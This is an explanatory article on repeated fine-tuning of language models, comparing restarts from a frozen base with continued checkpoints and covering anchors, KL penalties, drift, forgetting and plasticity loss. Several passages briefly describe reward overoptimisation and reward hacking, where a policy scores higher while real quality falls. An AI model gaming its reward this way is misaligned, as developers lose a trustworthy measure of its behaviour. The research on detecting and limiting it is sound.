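# Restarting from the base model or continuing the last checkpoint in repeated fine-tuning

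## The two procedures and the three choices behind them

Repeated fine-tuning updates a trained language model in successive rounds, as new data arrive or as its developers find faults to correct. In each round, developers collect data, train the model on them, and release the result or sample from it to get data for the next round. At the end of the round, they save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as a checkpoint. They can continue in the next round by loading that checkpoint and training it further. Or they can restart by loading a fixed earlier model, called the frozen base, and training it again, usually on all the data collected so far.

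### Why models go through several rounds

A developer first pretrains a language model, adjusting randomly initialised weights until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. To improve this, the developer uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on a much smaller set of prompts and good responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used 3,200 human-written examples for this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

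People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so preference training uses comparisons. Developers sample two answers to the same prompt, ask a person which is better, and train a reward model on many such judgements to score answers in the person's place. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, or "policy", towards answers that score highly. The whole pipeline is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

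Developers rarely let the policy chase the score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the anchor. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the standard form, in which $R$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty:

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)}$$

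The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but it still uses an anchor.

Wolf and colleagues explain that developers repeat this pipeline because the reward model's scores become unreliable during a single pass. The reward model learned from answers that the policy gave before training, and training makes the policy's answers less like those examples. The policy can then score higher while the quality that the score is meant to measure falls, which is called overoptimisation. Sampling fresh answers from the updated policy, collecting new preferences on them and training again brings the reward model up to date.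 Developers also run further rounds because, in self-training, a better model produces better training data for its successor, and because companies with a deployed model keep receiving new feedback from users.

### Both procedures in pseudocode

Here is a chain that continues, training each time on the newest data:

```
model = base
for each round:
    new_data = collect(model)
    model = train(start=model, data=new_data)
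```

And here is one that restarts:

```
model = base
dataset = empty
for each round:
    dataset = dataset + collect(model)
    model = train(start=base, data=dataset)
```

With the same data and settings, both loops do the same training in the first round, because the only checkpoint so far is the base model. They differ from the second round on. The latest model generates the samples in both loops, so it still influences a restarted round even though training begins from the base model's weights. At the start of a continued round, samples from the last checkpoint are on-policy, meaning that they come from the current version of the model being trained. In a restarted round, they come from a different model, and the base model might rarely have produced them.

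AI agents that train models also have to choose between restarting and continuing. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave such agents about ten hours to improve small language models. In the pooled logs, the researchers counted 322 cases of continuing from the best checkpoint and 133 of training from the base again. They think the time limit probably explains the preference, so the count is weak evidence of which procedure gives the better model.

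### What "retrain from base" leaves open

"Retrain from base" specifies only the starting weights. Developers still have to choose the data (the latest round's, or the accumulated data kept from every round so far) and the anchor (the base or the last checkpoint). Published methods combine these choices freely.

One of the three choices is whether to train on data from every round or only the newest. In STaR, a model trains on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, restart from the pretrained model in every round to avoid overfitting, but train only on the newest solutions. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, sort a family of related methods, including ReST-EM, into "resetting" and "accumulating". The label "accumulating" is easy to misread, because it refers to continuing from the last weights rather than to keeping old data.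 The paper's formulas for both groups use only the current round's data.

When each round restarts from the base model and trains only on the newest data, neither the weights nor the dataset retains anything directly from earlier rounds. What earlier models learned survives only to the extent that it shows in the latest model's samples. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) built a supervised loop this way in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* to study whether a personality trait passes from one generation of models to the next when generated text is the only channel between them.

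With an accumulated dataset, old data stay in play. In *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026), each round merges new data with the old and trains a fresh LoRA, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model untouched. The new LoRA goes directly onto the original model and not on top of its predecessor. Accumulated data also work with continued weights. *EVO-WAM* (2026), a method for models that generate video and actions, trains the last checkpoint in round $r$ on the original training data and the verified data of every round:

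$$\theta_r \leftarrow \text{SFT}(\theta_{r-1};\ \mathcal{D}_{\text{base}}, \mathcal{D}_1, \dots, \mathcal{D}_r)$$

Replay mixes some old data into training on new data, a middle option between using only the newest data and using all of it. In *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), an automated system for improving a model after pretraining, the fourth trial in one chain combined about 23,400 new synthetic examples with 13,000 replayed ones. That trial was unsuccessful, and the fifth went back to the third checkpoint, which shows that continuing doesn't have to start from the most recent weights.

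The anchor is the choice that descriptions of a training run most easily pass over. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the SFT model as the typical anchor for DPO. When developers repeat DPO, though, they often move the anchor along. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) takes the last round's policy as the reference in place of the original base, and Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, do the same. The DPO part of their loss for a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, with the answers simplified to single symbols, is

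$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{M_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{M_t(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{M_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{M_t(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $M_\theta$ is the model in training, $M_t$ is the previous round's model and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since training starts from $M_t$, both fractions equal 1 at the first step. The anchor holds the model near last round's behaviour, however far that already lies from the base.

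*TPMM-DPO* (2026) objects to using one round's policy as the next round's reference, because noisy preferences can bias the policy and that bias then enters the next round's objective. However, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a method called M-DPO got better results with an updated reference than with a fixed one.

In RLHF the data choice applies to the reward model, which has its own starting weights. Wolf and colleagues always train the reward model from the same initial checkpoint, but they vary whether the policy starts from the SFT model, the last policy or a blend of weights. They note that Anthropic's 2022 work started the policy from the SFT model each time. The table compares several of these combinations. Plain supervised training has no anchor, because its loss contains no reference model.

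| Method | Starting weights | Data | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues | Restart from the pretrained model | Newest round | None |
| *Survival is the Only Reward* | Restart from the original model, with a new LoRA | Accumulated, plus replay | None |
| DPO variant that restarts, by Roe and colleagues | Restart from the initial model | Newest round | Initial model |
| "From SFT" option, by Wolf and colleagues | Restart from the SFT model | Newest, accumulated or a sample, for the reward model | SFT model |
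| Iterative RPO, by Pang and colleagues | Continue | Newest round | Last checkpoint |
| *EVO-WAM* | Continue | Accumulated, plus the original training data | None |

The distinction matters for interpreting experiments as well as for designing a run. Roe and colleagues found that traits grew stronger over rounds of continued DPO but mostly did not when each round restarted from the initial model. Their set-up uses each round's starting model as the anchor, so restarting reset both the weights and the anchor. The comparison shows that resetting both made a difference, but it cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the anchor.

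### A continued chain: Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues' sequence of models starts with M0, which is Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta with no fine-tuning. They then trained M0 with supervised learning on 3,200 instruction examples and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer out of five to produce M1.

From there the model supplied its own preference data. M1 generated four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times, and the average of the three grades was the answer's score. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, unless their scores tied. This gave 3,964 pairs, and training M1 on them with DPO produced M2. M2 then generated and graded answers in the same way, which gave 6,942 pairs, and training M2 on those with DPO produced M3. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% for M1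 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3.

So each DPO round starts from the previous model's weights and trains only on the newest pairs. A table in the paper lists M2's training data as the seed examples plus the new pairs, which is easy to mistake for an accumulated dataset. The seed examples are listed because M1 was trained on them and M2 started from M1's weights. A restart at the last step would have gone back to M1, or to M0 and through the supervised stage again, and then trained on all 10,906 pairs together.

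### What "base" can mean

Restarting from the base in that example could mean returning to M0 or M1, because authors use "base" for both sorts of model. Yuan and colleagues mean a pretrained model. Pang and colleagues also label their M0 the "Base LLM", but it is the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which had already been through instruction training. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the "base policy" is Pythia-410M, a small pretrained model, after supervised fine-tuning. In *DRIFT* (2025), a method for learning from dissatisfied users, the "base model checkpoint" changes between iterations, so the phrase means the last checkpoint, and "training from the base" would mean continuing.

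"Base model" is most useful as a term for the fixed set of weights to which every restart returns, whatever training those weights had before. The choice of weights determines how much a restart undoes. Returning to a pretrained model removes the direct effect of all fine-tuning on the weights, while returning to an SFT model keeps the effects of supervised fine-tuning, including any mistakes made during that stage.

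### Continuing a chain and resuming a run

Continuing also differs from resuming a run that a crash or time limit cut short. Resuming restores the weights and the rest of the training program's state so that the same run can carry on where it stopped. That state includes the step count, the scheduler that sets the learning rate for each step, and the optimizer, which turns errors into weight changes and usually keeps running averages of recent gradients.

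AWS's *Continuous customization*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud training service, distinguishes continuing from an earlier job from resuming it. Continuing loads the earlier job's LoRA weights but resets the optimizer, scheduler and step counter, and it allows new data or a different training technique. Resuming restores the optimizer state and allows only the same technique. Confusingly, the setting for choosing which earlier job to continue from is called `resume_from_path`.

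In Yuan and colleagues' DPO training, the learning rate falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. If the next round restarts that schedule, its first steps use a rate ten times higher than the previous round's last steps, on weights that had been settling at the low rate. Anyone checking a log can usually tell whether a reset happened from the step counter and learning rate at the start of the round.

### Drift and intended change

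Every round of fine-tuning is meant to change the model. Drift is change in behaviour over rounds that nobody intended and that the current data do not require. One form of drift is forgetting, in which the model loses an earlier ability through later training.

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, make a similar distinction measurable for a single round of fine-tuning. They call unintended changes outside the target task "off-target drifts", pick a set of reference prompts on which behaviour should stay as it was, and compute the average KL divergence between the base and the fine-tuned model on those prompts:

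$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

Across the reference prompts, the average probability of any kind of undesirable output can increase by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 nats allows an increase of at most 10 percentage points. KL divergence treats good and bad changes alike, so separating them depends on the choice of prompts, and $D$ misses any change that no reference prompt brings out. $D$ is also not interchangeable with the KL figure in an RLHF training log, which averages over the new model's answers instead of the base model's.

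The Self-Rewarding chain shows how hard it can be to identify forgetting. The win rate rose, as intended, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 57.5% for M1 to 53.1% for M3, and accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. Accuracy on the broad knowledge test MMLU stayed at about 69%. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on such benchmarks as roughly maintained and say that some decline is unsurprising because their prompts had little to do with these skills. Mild forgetting would also produce this pattern, but drops of a few points over three iterations in a single setting are weak evidence of it.

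Answer length is the harder case. The average rose from 1,092 for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3, and the authors acknowledge that length may have contributed to the win rate. Longer answers were not a stated goal, but the graded pairs may have favoured them. Comparing the lengths of winning and losing answers in the two sets of pairs would help test this. If the winners were longer, the growth probably came from the data, and restarting on the same pairs would likely reproduce it.

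## How drift compounds when each round starts from the last checkpoint

Faulty training data can change a model's behaviour whichever weights a round starts from. Continuing from the last checkpoint adds another source of drift, because the side effects of one round remain in the weights when the next begins. Small errors can add up, and new training can overwrite old abilities. If the reference model used to limit change is updated along with the trained model, the same shift can also repeat each round. Over many rounds, the model's answers may become less varied and the model may become harder to train. Drift can also pass between models through generated text, which restarting does not prevent.

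### Errors that add up

Suppose a developer tracks one behaviour that no round's data are meant to change, such as how often the model refuses harmless requests. A convenient scale is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing. Each round shifts this number a little by accident, because of the random order of the examples, say, or because training on something else disturbed shared weights. Call the shift in round $i$ $e_i$, and suppose that it has mean $b$ and variance $s^2$ and that the rounds are independent. After $k$ continued rounds, the total error has

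$$\text{mean} = kb, \qquad \text{variance} = ks^2.$$

Over $k$ chained rounds, the typical size of the random error grows with $\sqrt{k}$ and the total error from the constant bias grows with $k$, so the bias dominates in a long enough chain. A restart trains once from the base, so it incurs one error, with mean $b$ and variance $s^2$, however many rounds came before.

With $s = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, sixteen continued rounds give a bias of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 0.05 and 0.2 for a restart. The bias alone would raise a 5% refusal rate to about 10% after the continued rounds, but only to 5.2% after a restart.

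This comparison makes the restart look better than it should by giving it the same error as a single continued round. A restart in round sixteen trains on sixteen rounds of accumulated data and has to move the model further from its starting point. If mean error and variance both grow in proportion to the amount of training, the restart ends up with the same mean error, $16b$, and variance, $16s^2$, as the chain.

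The kind of data may matter too. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused significantly less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised training also forgot much less when the model generated fresh training data at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data), but samples from the initial model alone were not enough. A chain of short rounds that each start with fresh samples resembles the set-up that regenerates data every epoch. A restart on the accumulated dataset trains on samples from a series of other models, so the single error it introduces could well be larger than the error from one continued round.

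The assumption that errors are independent across rounds is also doubtful. If the errors of any two rounds have correlation $\rho$, the chain's variance becomes $ks^2 + k(k-1)\rho s^2$. After sixteen rounds, a correlation of 0.2 gives twice the standard deviation of independent errors. *StaQ* (2025), a reinforcement learning paper, gives two reasons to expect correlation: successive iterations often reuse the same network, and their training data overlap. In its tests on simple environments, however, a weighted average of recent errors fell below the latest error as training went on, so the errors partly cancelled.

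The sum also changes if something pulls the model back towards the base. Suppose that each round keeps only a fraction $a$ of the displacement $x$ that earlier rounds left, and then adds its own error:

$$x_k = a\,x_{k-1} + e_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a^{k-i} e_i, \qquad 0 \le a < 1$$

With this pull, old errors fade geometrically, so the bias stays below $b/(1-a)$ and the variance below $s^2/(1-a^2)$ however long the chain runs. In the example, $a = 0.8$ limits the bias to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.33. A restart corresponds to $a = 0$ and a chain with no pull to $a = 1$, with a range of procedures in between. The pull can come from replay or from a penalty for moving away from the base model. Both may weaken intended changes along with the errors unless the data keep renewing those changes.

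### A moving anchor

In preference training, the KL penalty supplies a pull towards the base only while the anchor stays at the base. To see what happens when the anchor moves, take a single prompt, let $r(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$, and let training choose the probabilities $p$ that maximise

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{anchor}}).$$

Now define a candidate solution $p^*(y) = p_{\text{anchor}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

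$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best choice. Full optimisation therefore multiplies each answer's probability under the anchor by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales.

If the developer makes the result the next anchor and trains on the same reward again, the same multiplication happens again. After $n$ rounds,

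$$p_n(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,r(y)}{\beta}\right) = p_{\text{base}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta/n}\right).$$

So $n$ rounds with a moving anchor allow as much movement as one round with the penalty cut to $\beta/n$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equivalence. If the reward changes between rounds, the exponent contains the sum of all the rewards so far, including any the developer has since withdrawn.

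As an example, the base model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and one of them is flawed. A faulty reward scores the flawed answer higher by $\beta$, which adds 1 to its log-odds in every round. The developer finds the fault after five rounds, and in round six the repaired reward scores both answers equally.

| | Continue, anchor moves | Restart, anchor at the base |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the flawed answer after round five | 0.993 | 0.731 |
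| KL divergence from the base, in nats | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| KL divergence from the round's own anchor, in nats | 0.005 | 0.11 |
| Probability of the flawed answer after round six | 0.993 | 0.5 |

In round six, the repaired reward scores both answers equally, so a restart returns to the base model's even split. The chain stays where it was, because it is anchored to the round-five model and an equal reward doesn't push it away. Even if the repaired reward favoured the sound answer by $\beta$, the chain's probability of giving the unsound answer would fall only to 0.982 in that round, while a restart's would fall to 0.269. The restart gets this benefit only if the fault is completely gone, so the developer must also correct or drop any faulty judgements in the accumulated dataset.

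The third row can mislead anyone reading a training log. In round five the chain moves only 0.005 nats from its own anchor, so the logged KL is tiny when the model is furthest from the base. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that refreshing the reference changes what the KL figure means and weakens the anchor to the base model's capability. It recommends keeping the base as the reference and tightening $\beta$ or stopping earlier. A fixed anchor doesn't guarantee safety, though. The same paper describes runs with too weak a penalty, where the reward rises steadily while held-out test scores fall, typically between steps 100 and 300.

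Developers still have a reason to move the anchor. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the method ProRL resets its reference model because the accumulated KL divergence from a fixed one comes to dominate the objective after a few hundred steps, and learning stalls. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in image generation: a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model limits drift and reward hacking, but a large penalty slows learning.

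A moving anchor should help when every round makes a fresh estimate of the same quantity with independent noise. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) studies reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, where the policy again depends on the sum of all earlier value estimates. Over $k$ rounds, the true signal in that sum grows with $k$ and independent noise only with $\sqrt{k}$, so the noise shrinks relative to the signal. A constant bias grows as fast as the signal, so the faulty reward in the example never averages out.

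### Why the starting weights still matter

The derivation does not depend on the starting weights. With the anchor fixed at the base and full optimisation, a model that continued from round five would also end at $p_{\text{base}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and in the example it would return to 0.5 in round six. In theory, then, moving the anchor back to the base would be enough to undo the drift.

Real training rarely gets that far. Write $u$ for the log-odds of the flawed answer, $p$ for its probability and $\Delta r$ for its advantage in reward. With the anchor at the base, the gradient of the objective with respect to $u$ is

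$$\frac{dJ}{du} = p(1-p)\,(\Delta r - \beta u).$$

At $u = 5$ with the fault repaired, the pull back towards the base has strength $0.033\beta$. The push that began the drift, at $u = 0$ with $\Delta r = \beta$, had strength $0.25\beta$, so the return starts at about 13% of the drift's initial speed. Sampling makes the return harder still, because only about 5% of groups of eight answers to the prompt will contain at least one sound answer to reinforce.

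A neural network also can't set its answer to each prompt separately, and the objective covers only the prompts in training. Two runs can therefore agree closely on those prompts but differ on others, depending on the weights they started from.

Ackermann and colleagues provide direct evidence that the route matters. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled answer against the average for the same prompt. They used one reward model throughout and a larger "gold" model as the final judge. They compared a fixed anchor with one that was moved to the current policy every 200 steps. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against reference summaries was 62.2% with the fixed anchor and 78.1% with the moving one. The moving anchor also did clearly better in two of the other three models, and the two tied in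 the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested, at 82.5% and 82.0%.

Under the $\beta/n$ rule, five rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ should match one long run at $\beta = 0.06$. Both earned similar scores from the reward model used in training, but Ackermann and colleagues found that the five rounds, with their moving anchor, earned a significantly higher gold score. They attribute this to long training at each anchor, which moves the policy into flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the reward and the reward model is more accurate.

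That result suggests that not every moving anchor is harmful, but it doesn't show whether moving anchors are safe in repeated fine-tuning. On a second, instruction-following task, the moving anchor scored 17.4% against the fixed anchor's 16.9% at half a billion parameters, but 49.2% against 52.8% at three billion. These were also single runs against one reward model, and nobody repaired a fault halfway through to see whether its effects lasted.

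### Forgetting and the order of tasks

All of a model's abilities depend on the same weights. When a round trains on one task, the loss does not penalize damage to the others, and an update that helps the new task can harm an old one. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes forgetting as drift on the kind of text used in pretraining, and argues that a model with enough capacity can learn new data without forgetting. Most of its experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and a single new task.

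The largest losses appear when a chain trains on quite different tasks in turn. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on four tasks one after another, starting with intent classification, which sorts customers' messages by what they want. Training all the weights on the later tasks lowered the intent classification score from 99.5 to 25.9, while training only a LoRA left it at 78.6. When the order was reversed, intent classification came last and scored 98.9. Writing chatbot responses came first and fell to 27.4, compared with 42.3 for a model trained on that task alone. *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal* (2025) found the same pattern with mathematics problems and open-ended instructions, where whichever came first lost 16 to 24 points.

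These experiments don't isolate the effect of the starting weights, because each stage also trained only on its own task's data. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* recommends retraining across tasks, or adding a separate specialist, where feasible. Restarting from the base on the accumulated dataset mixes the tasks so that none comes last, but continuing from the last checkpoint on the same dataset would too. The results therefore support keeping old data at least as much as they support returning to the base.

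Ordinary post-training seems to cause less forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a stage of training. They counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before and incorrectly afterwards, then subtracted the share expected from guessing. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate (moderate means roughly 10% to 20% of questions), with higher losses in culture and general knowledge. Average scores can hide these losses, because a model that forgets 100 questions out of 1,000 but gains 120 others still improves by two percentage points.

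Some of the losses that Harmon and colleagues examined by hand came from poor instruction-following, not necessarily from lost knowledge. For example, a coding model wrapped its answer in code. Each of their comparisons also covers only one stage, so it estimates the error from one round but provides little evidence about whether errors would accumulate over ten.

Training settings also make a large difference. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) revisited earlier experiments with Qwen2.5-7B on science questions and tool use, and found that settings with similar gains on the new task differed substantially in how much of the old ability they preserved. Even when the researchers chose settings purely for the new task, they had difficulty reproducing the amount of forgetting reported in earlier work, although their scores for the model before fine-tuning closely matched the earlier ones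 (an average of 64.97% against 65.5%). A large drop in old abilities in a sequential experiment may therefore be partly due to poorly chosen settings.

A later round of fine-tuning can reverse some of the loss from an earlier one. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), researchers fine-tuned an image-and-text model on five tasks in sequence and tested it on other tasks after each one. Training it to count objects cut its average score on those held-out tasks from 0.76 to 0.63. Training on the next task, questions about pathology images, brought the average back to 0.74. When the tasks came in a different order, the average also rebounded after a bird-recognition task. The researchers conclude that much of the "forgotten" information was only temporarily inaccessible. Adding up the loss from each round would have overstated the final damage, and testing only after the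 counting round would have been misleading.

### Turnover within a single run

A model can forget within a single round of training on one task. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, followed individual problems through one run of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. With GRPO, a problem that the model solves in every attempt contributes no reward gradient, since no attempt is better than the average. Training on other problems keeps changing the shared weights, and the model can start failing the problem it had solved. Once some attempts fail, the problem produces a gradient again, but only if training returns to it.

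In runs with Qwen3-VL-8B, validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of previously solved problems that the model now got wrong kept rising. In a separate run that deliberately revisited mastered problems, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) included at least one wrong attempt.

That 21% is weaker evidence than it looks. With eight attempts per review, the paper's default, a problem the model solves 97% of the time would fail the check in about 22% of reviews even if the model didn't change. The count of once-solved problems can also grow by luck, because each new test gives the model another chance to solve a problem. Qin and colleagues also ran a more convincing controlled comparison. Starting from a shared checkpoint, they reviewed the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps, and the gap in retention widened as the delay grew.

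Restarting from the base model stops losses from earlier runs carrying over in the weights, but this kind of forgetting still happens within the new run.

### Less varied answers

Qin and colleagues also cite earlier findings that this kind of reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. The model produces its already common solutions more often and loses some of the rarer ones.

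The moving-anchor formula suggests how repeated rounds could make this worse, even with a reward that never prefers a wrong answer. Suppose two methods of solving a problem are both correct and equally likely under the base model, but the reward scores one higher by $0.2\beta$, perhaps for neater formatting. One round from the base raises that method's probability to 55%, while twenty rounds with a moving anchor raise it to 98%.

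The next round then has less variety to learn from. If each solution has a 98% chance of using the favoured method, all eight solutions in a sample will use it about 85% of the time, compared with less than 1% if the chance is 55%. A developer who later wants the other method will seldom see it in the samples. Restarting from the base model restores the variety in the weights, but not in any training data that the narrowed model has already written.

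### Loss of the ability to learn

A model can also become worse at learning new things, as distinct from forgetting old ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

Much of the later work builds on Ash and Adams (2019), *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained small image classifiers to convergence on half of a dataset, then continued on the whole dataset, which is known as a warm start. They trained other networks on the whole dataset from new random weights. Both kinds fitted the training data equally well, but the warm-started networks usually did worse on unseen images. With the Adam optimizer, an 18-layer network reached 74.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a warm start and 78.0% from random weights. On CIFAR-100, which has more categories, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%. On a set of house-number images, they were nearly equal, at 93.5% and 93.6%.

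Ash and Adams then fed CIFAR-10 to the network in random batches of 1,000 images, adding each batch to all the earlier ones. The gap between continuing from the last checkpoint and training from scratch widened as more images arrived. Both networks had the same accumulated data from the same distribution, so neither lost data nor a change of task can explain the gap. Other learning rates and batch sizes could close it, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch. Even a few epochs on the first half of the data did harm.

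Their remedy, shrink-and-perturb, scales down the old weights before each round and adds a little random noise:

$$\theta_t^{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

In a simple network, shrinking the weights makes the predictions less confident but leaves the top choice unchanged. In an ordinary warm start, unseen examples produce much larger gradients than familiar ones, and shrink-and-perturb made the gradients more equal in size. The resulting network generalised about as well as one trained from scratch and still trained faster. Smaller values of $\lambda$, which shrink the weights more, tended to give better accuracy but longer training.

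*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) repeated the warm-start experiment with more kinds of network and with wrong labels in the first stage. Warm-started networks could still fit the data, reaching near-perfect training accuracy, but they generalised worse. The gap was larger when the first dataset was smaller or noisier, even though the second stage used the complete dataset with correct labels. Correcting the labels therefore did not fully undo the effect of training on bad ones, which makes this result a measured counterpart to the two-answer example. Of the existing methods tested, the most effective was a version of shrink-and-perturb that took 80% of each weight's value from the network's initial weights, combined with standard measures against overfitting.

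These results don't transfer directly to language models, because the alternative in the image experiments was a random network, while a restart in repeated fine-tuning returns to a pretrained model, which is itself a warm start. Ash and Adams note that their findings do not contradict the known benefits of pretraining.

### Plasticity and overtraining in language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested for plasticity loss in language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

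At first, larger models got better at learning Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse. The decline began right after the first cycle for the smallest models and after the seventh for one of 83 million parameters. The researchers fitted the number of language blocks $T$ before the decline to the number of parameters $P$:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

By extrapolation, a one-billion-parameter model would begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and a seven-billion-parameter model after about 9 trillion. The fit has visible outliers, and the extrapolation extends far beyond the largest model tested. The smaller models tested also declined when the languages were mixed from the start, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

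A fine-tuning round of 100,000 examples with 1,000 tokens each contains 0.1 billion tokens, so it would take 18,000 such rounds to reach 1.8 trillion tokens. If the extrapolation is roughly right, a long chain of fine-tuning rounds is unlikely to cause this sort of decline by itself. But Llama 3 8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, which is already past the predicted onset for a model of about its size. Restarting from such a base would not restore any plasticity it lost during pretraining.

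Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in OLMo-1B, a public model. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in its pretraining to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in the seven-billion-parameter model with up to 3 trillion tokens.

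The researchers propose that longer pretraining makes weights more sensitive to change. In controlled tests on models of 15 million to 90 million parameters, they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, or fine-tuned with a fixed learning rate. Both changes did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. A developer choosing a frozen base therefore can't assume that the latest pretraining checkpoint is the best one to return to.

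If successive fine-tuning rounds raised sensitivity in the same way, the errors in a chain would grow from round to round, and the summed-error model would understate the drift. This is a conjecture, because Springer and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining, not the number of fine-tuning rounds.

### Ten small fine-tunes or one large one

Some practitioners think this compounding drift makes little difference in everyday work. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) claims that ten fine-tunes of 100,000 examples each hardly differ in practice from one fine-tune of a million when the task is narrow, with a fixed prompt template and a well-defined set of outputs, such as summarising documents or extracting data. Baseten sells infrastructure for running models, and its position piece gives no measurements for the claim.

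We can split each round's error variance into a fixed part $c$, which comes with every new run, and a part $v$ for each example. A single run on a million examples then has variance $c + 1{,}000{,}000v$, and ten runs of 100,000 have a total of $10c + 1{,}000{,}000v$. The two are close if $c$ is small, which is plausible for supervised training when the ten parts are random samples of one stable dataset and the learning rate stays low throughout. The fixed part is likely to be larger if every round raises the learning rate again or makes many passes over its own 100,000 examples.

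Ash and Adams's experiment with random batches is the closest to a direct test, and its results count against the claim. Continuing from the last checkpoint did worse than restarting, even though all the images came from one distribution and each round trained on every earlier batch as well as the new one. This shows that the claim can fail, but the experiment used small image classifiers without pretraining, so it doesn't show whether the claim fails for language models.

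The claim looks much weaker when the ten parts differ. Intent classification is a very narrow task, yet its score fell from 99.5 to 25.9 after later rounds trained the model on other tasks. Baseten partly concedes this by advising developers to retrain if the distribution shifts, but they have to notice the shift first. Preference training is another exception, even if every round uses identical data. Ten fully optimised rounds on the same reward with a moving anchor are equivalent to one round with a tenth of the penalty.

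## Building the accumulated dataset, and the drift it can carry

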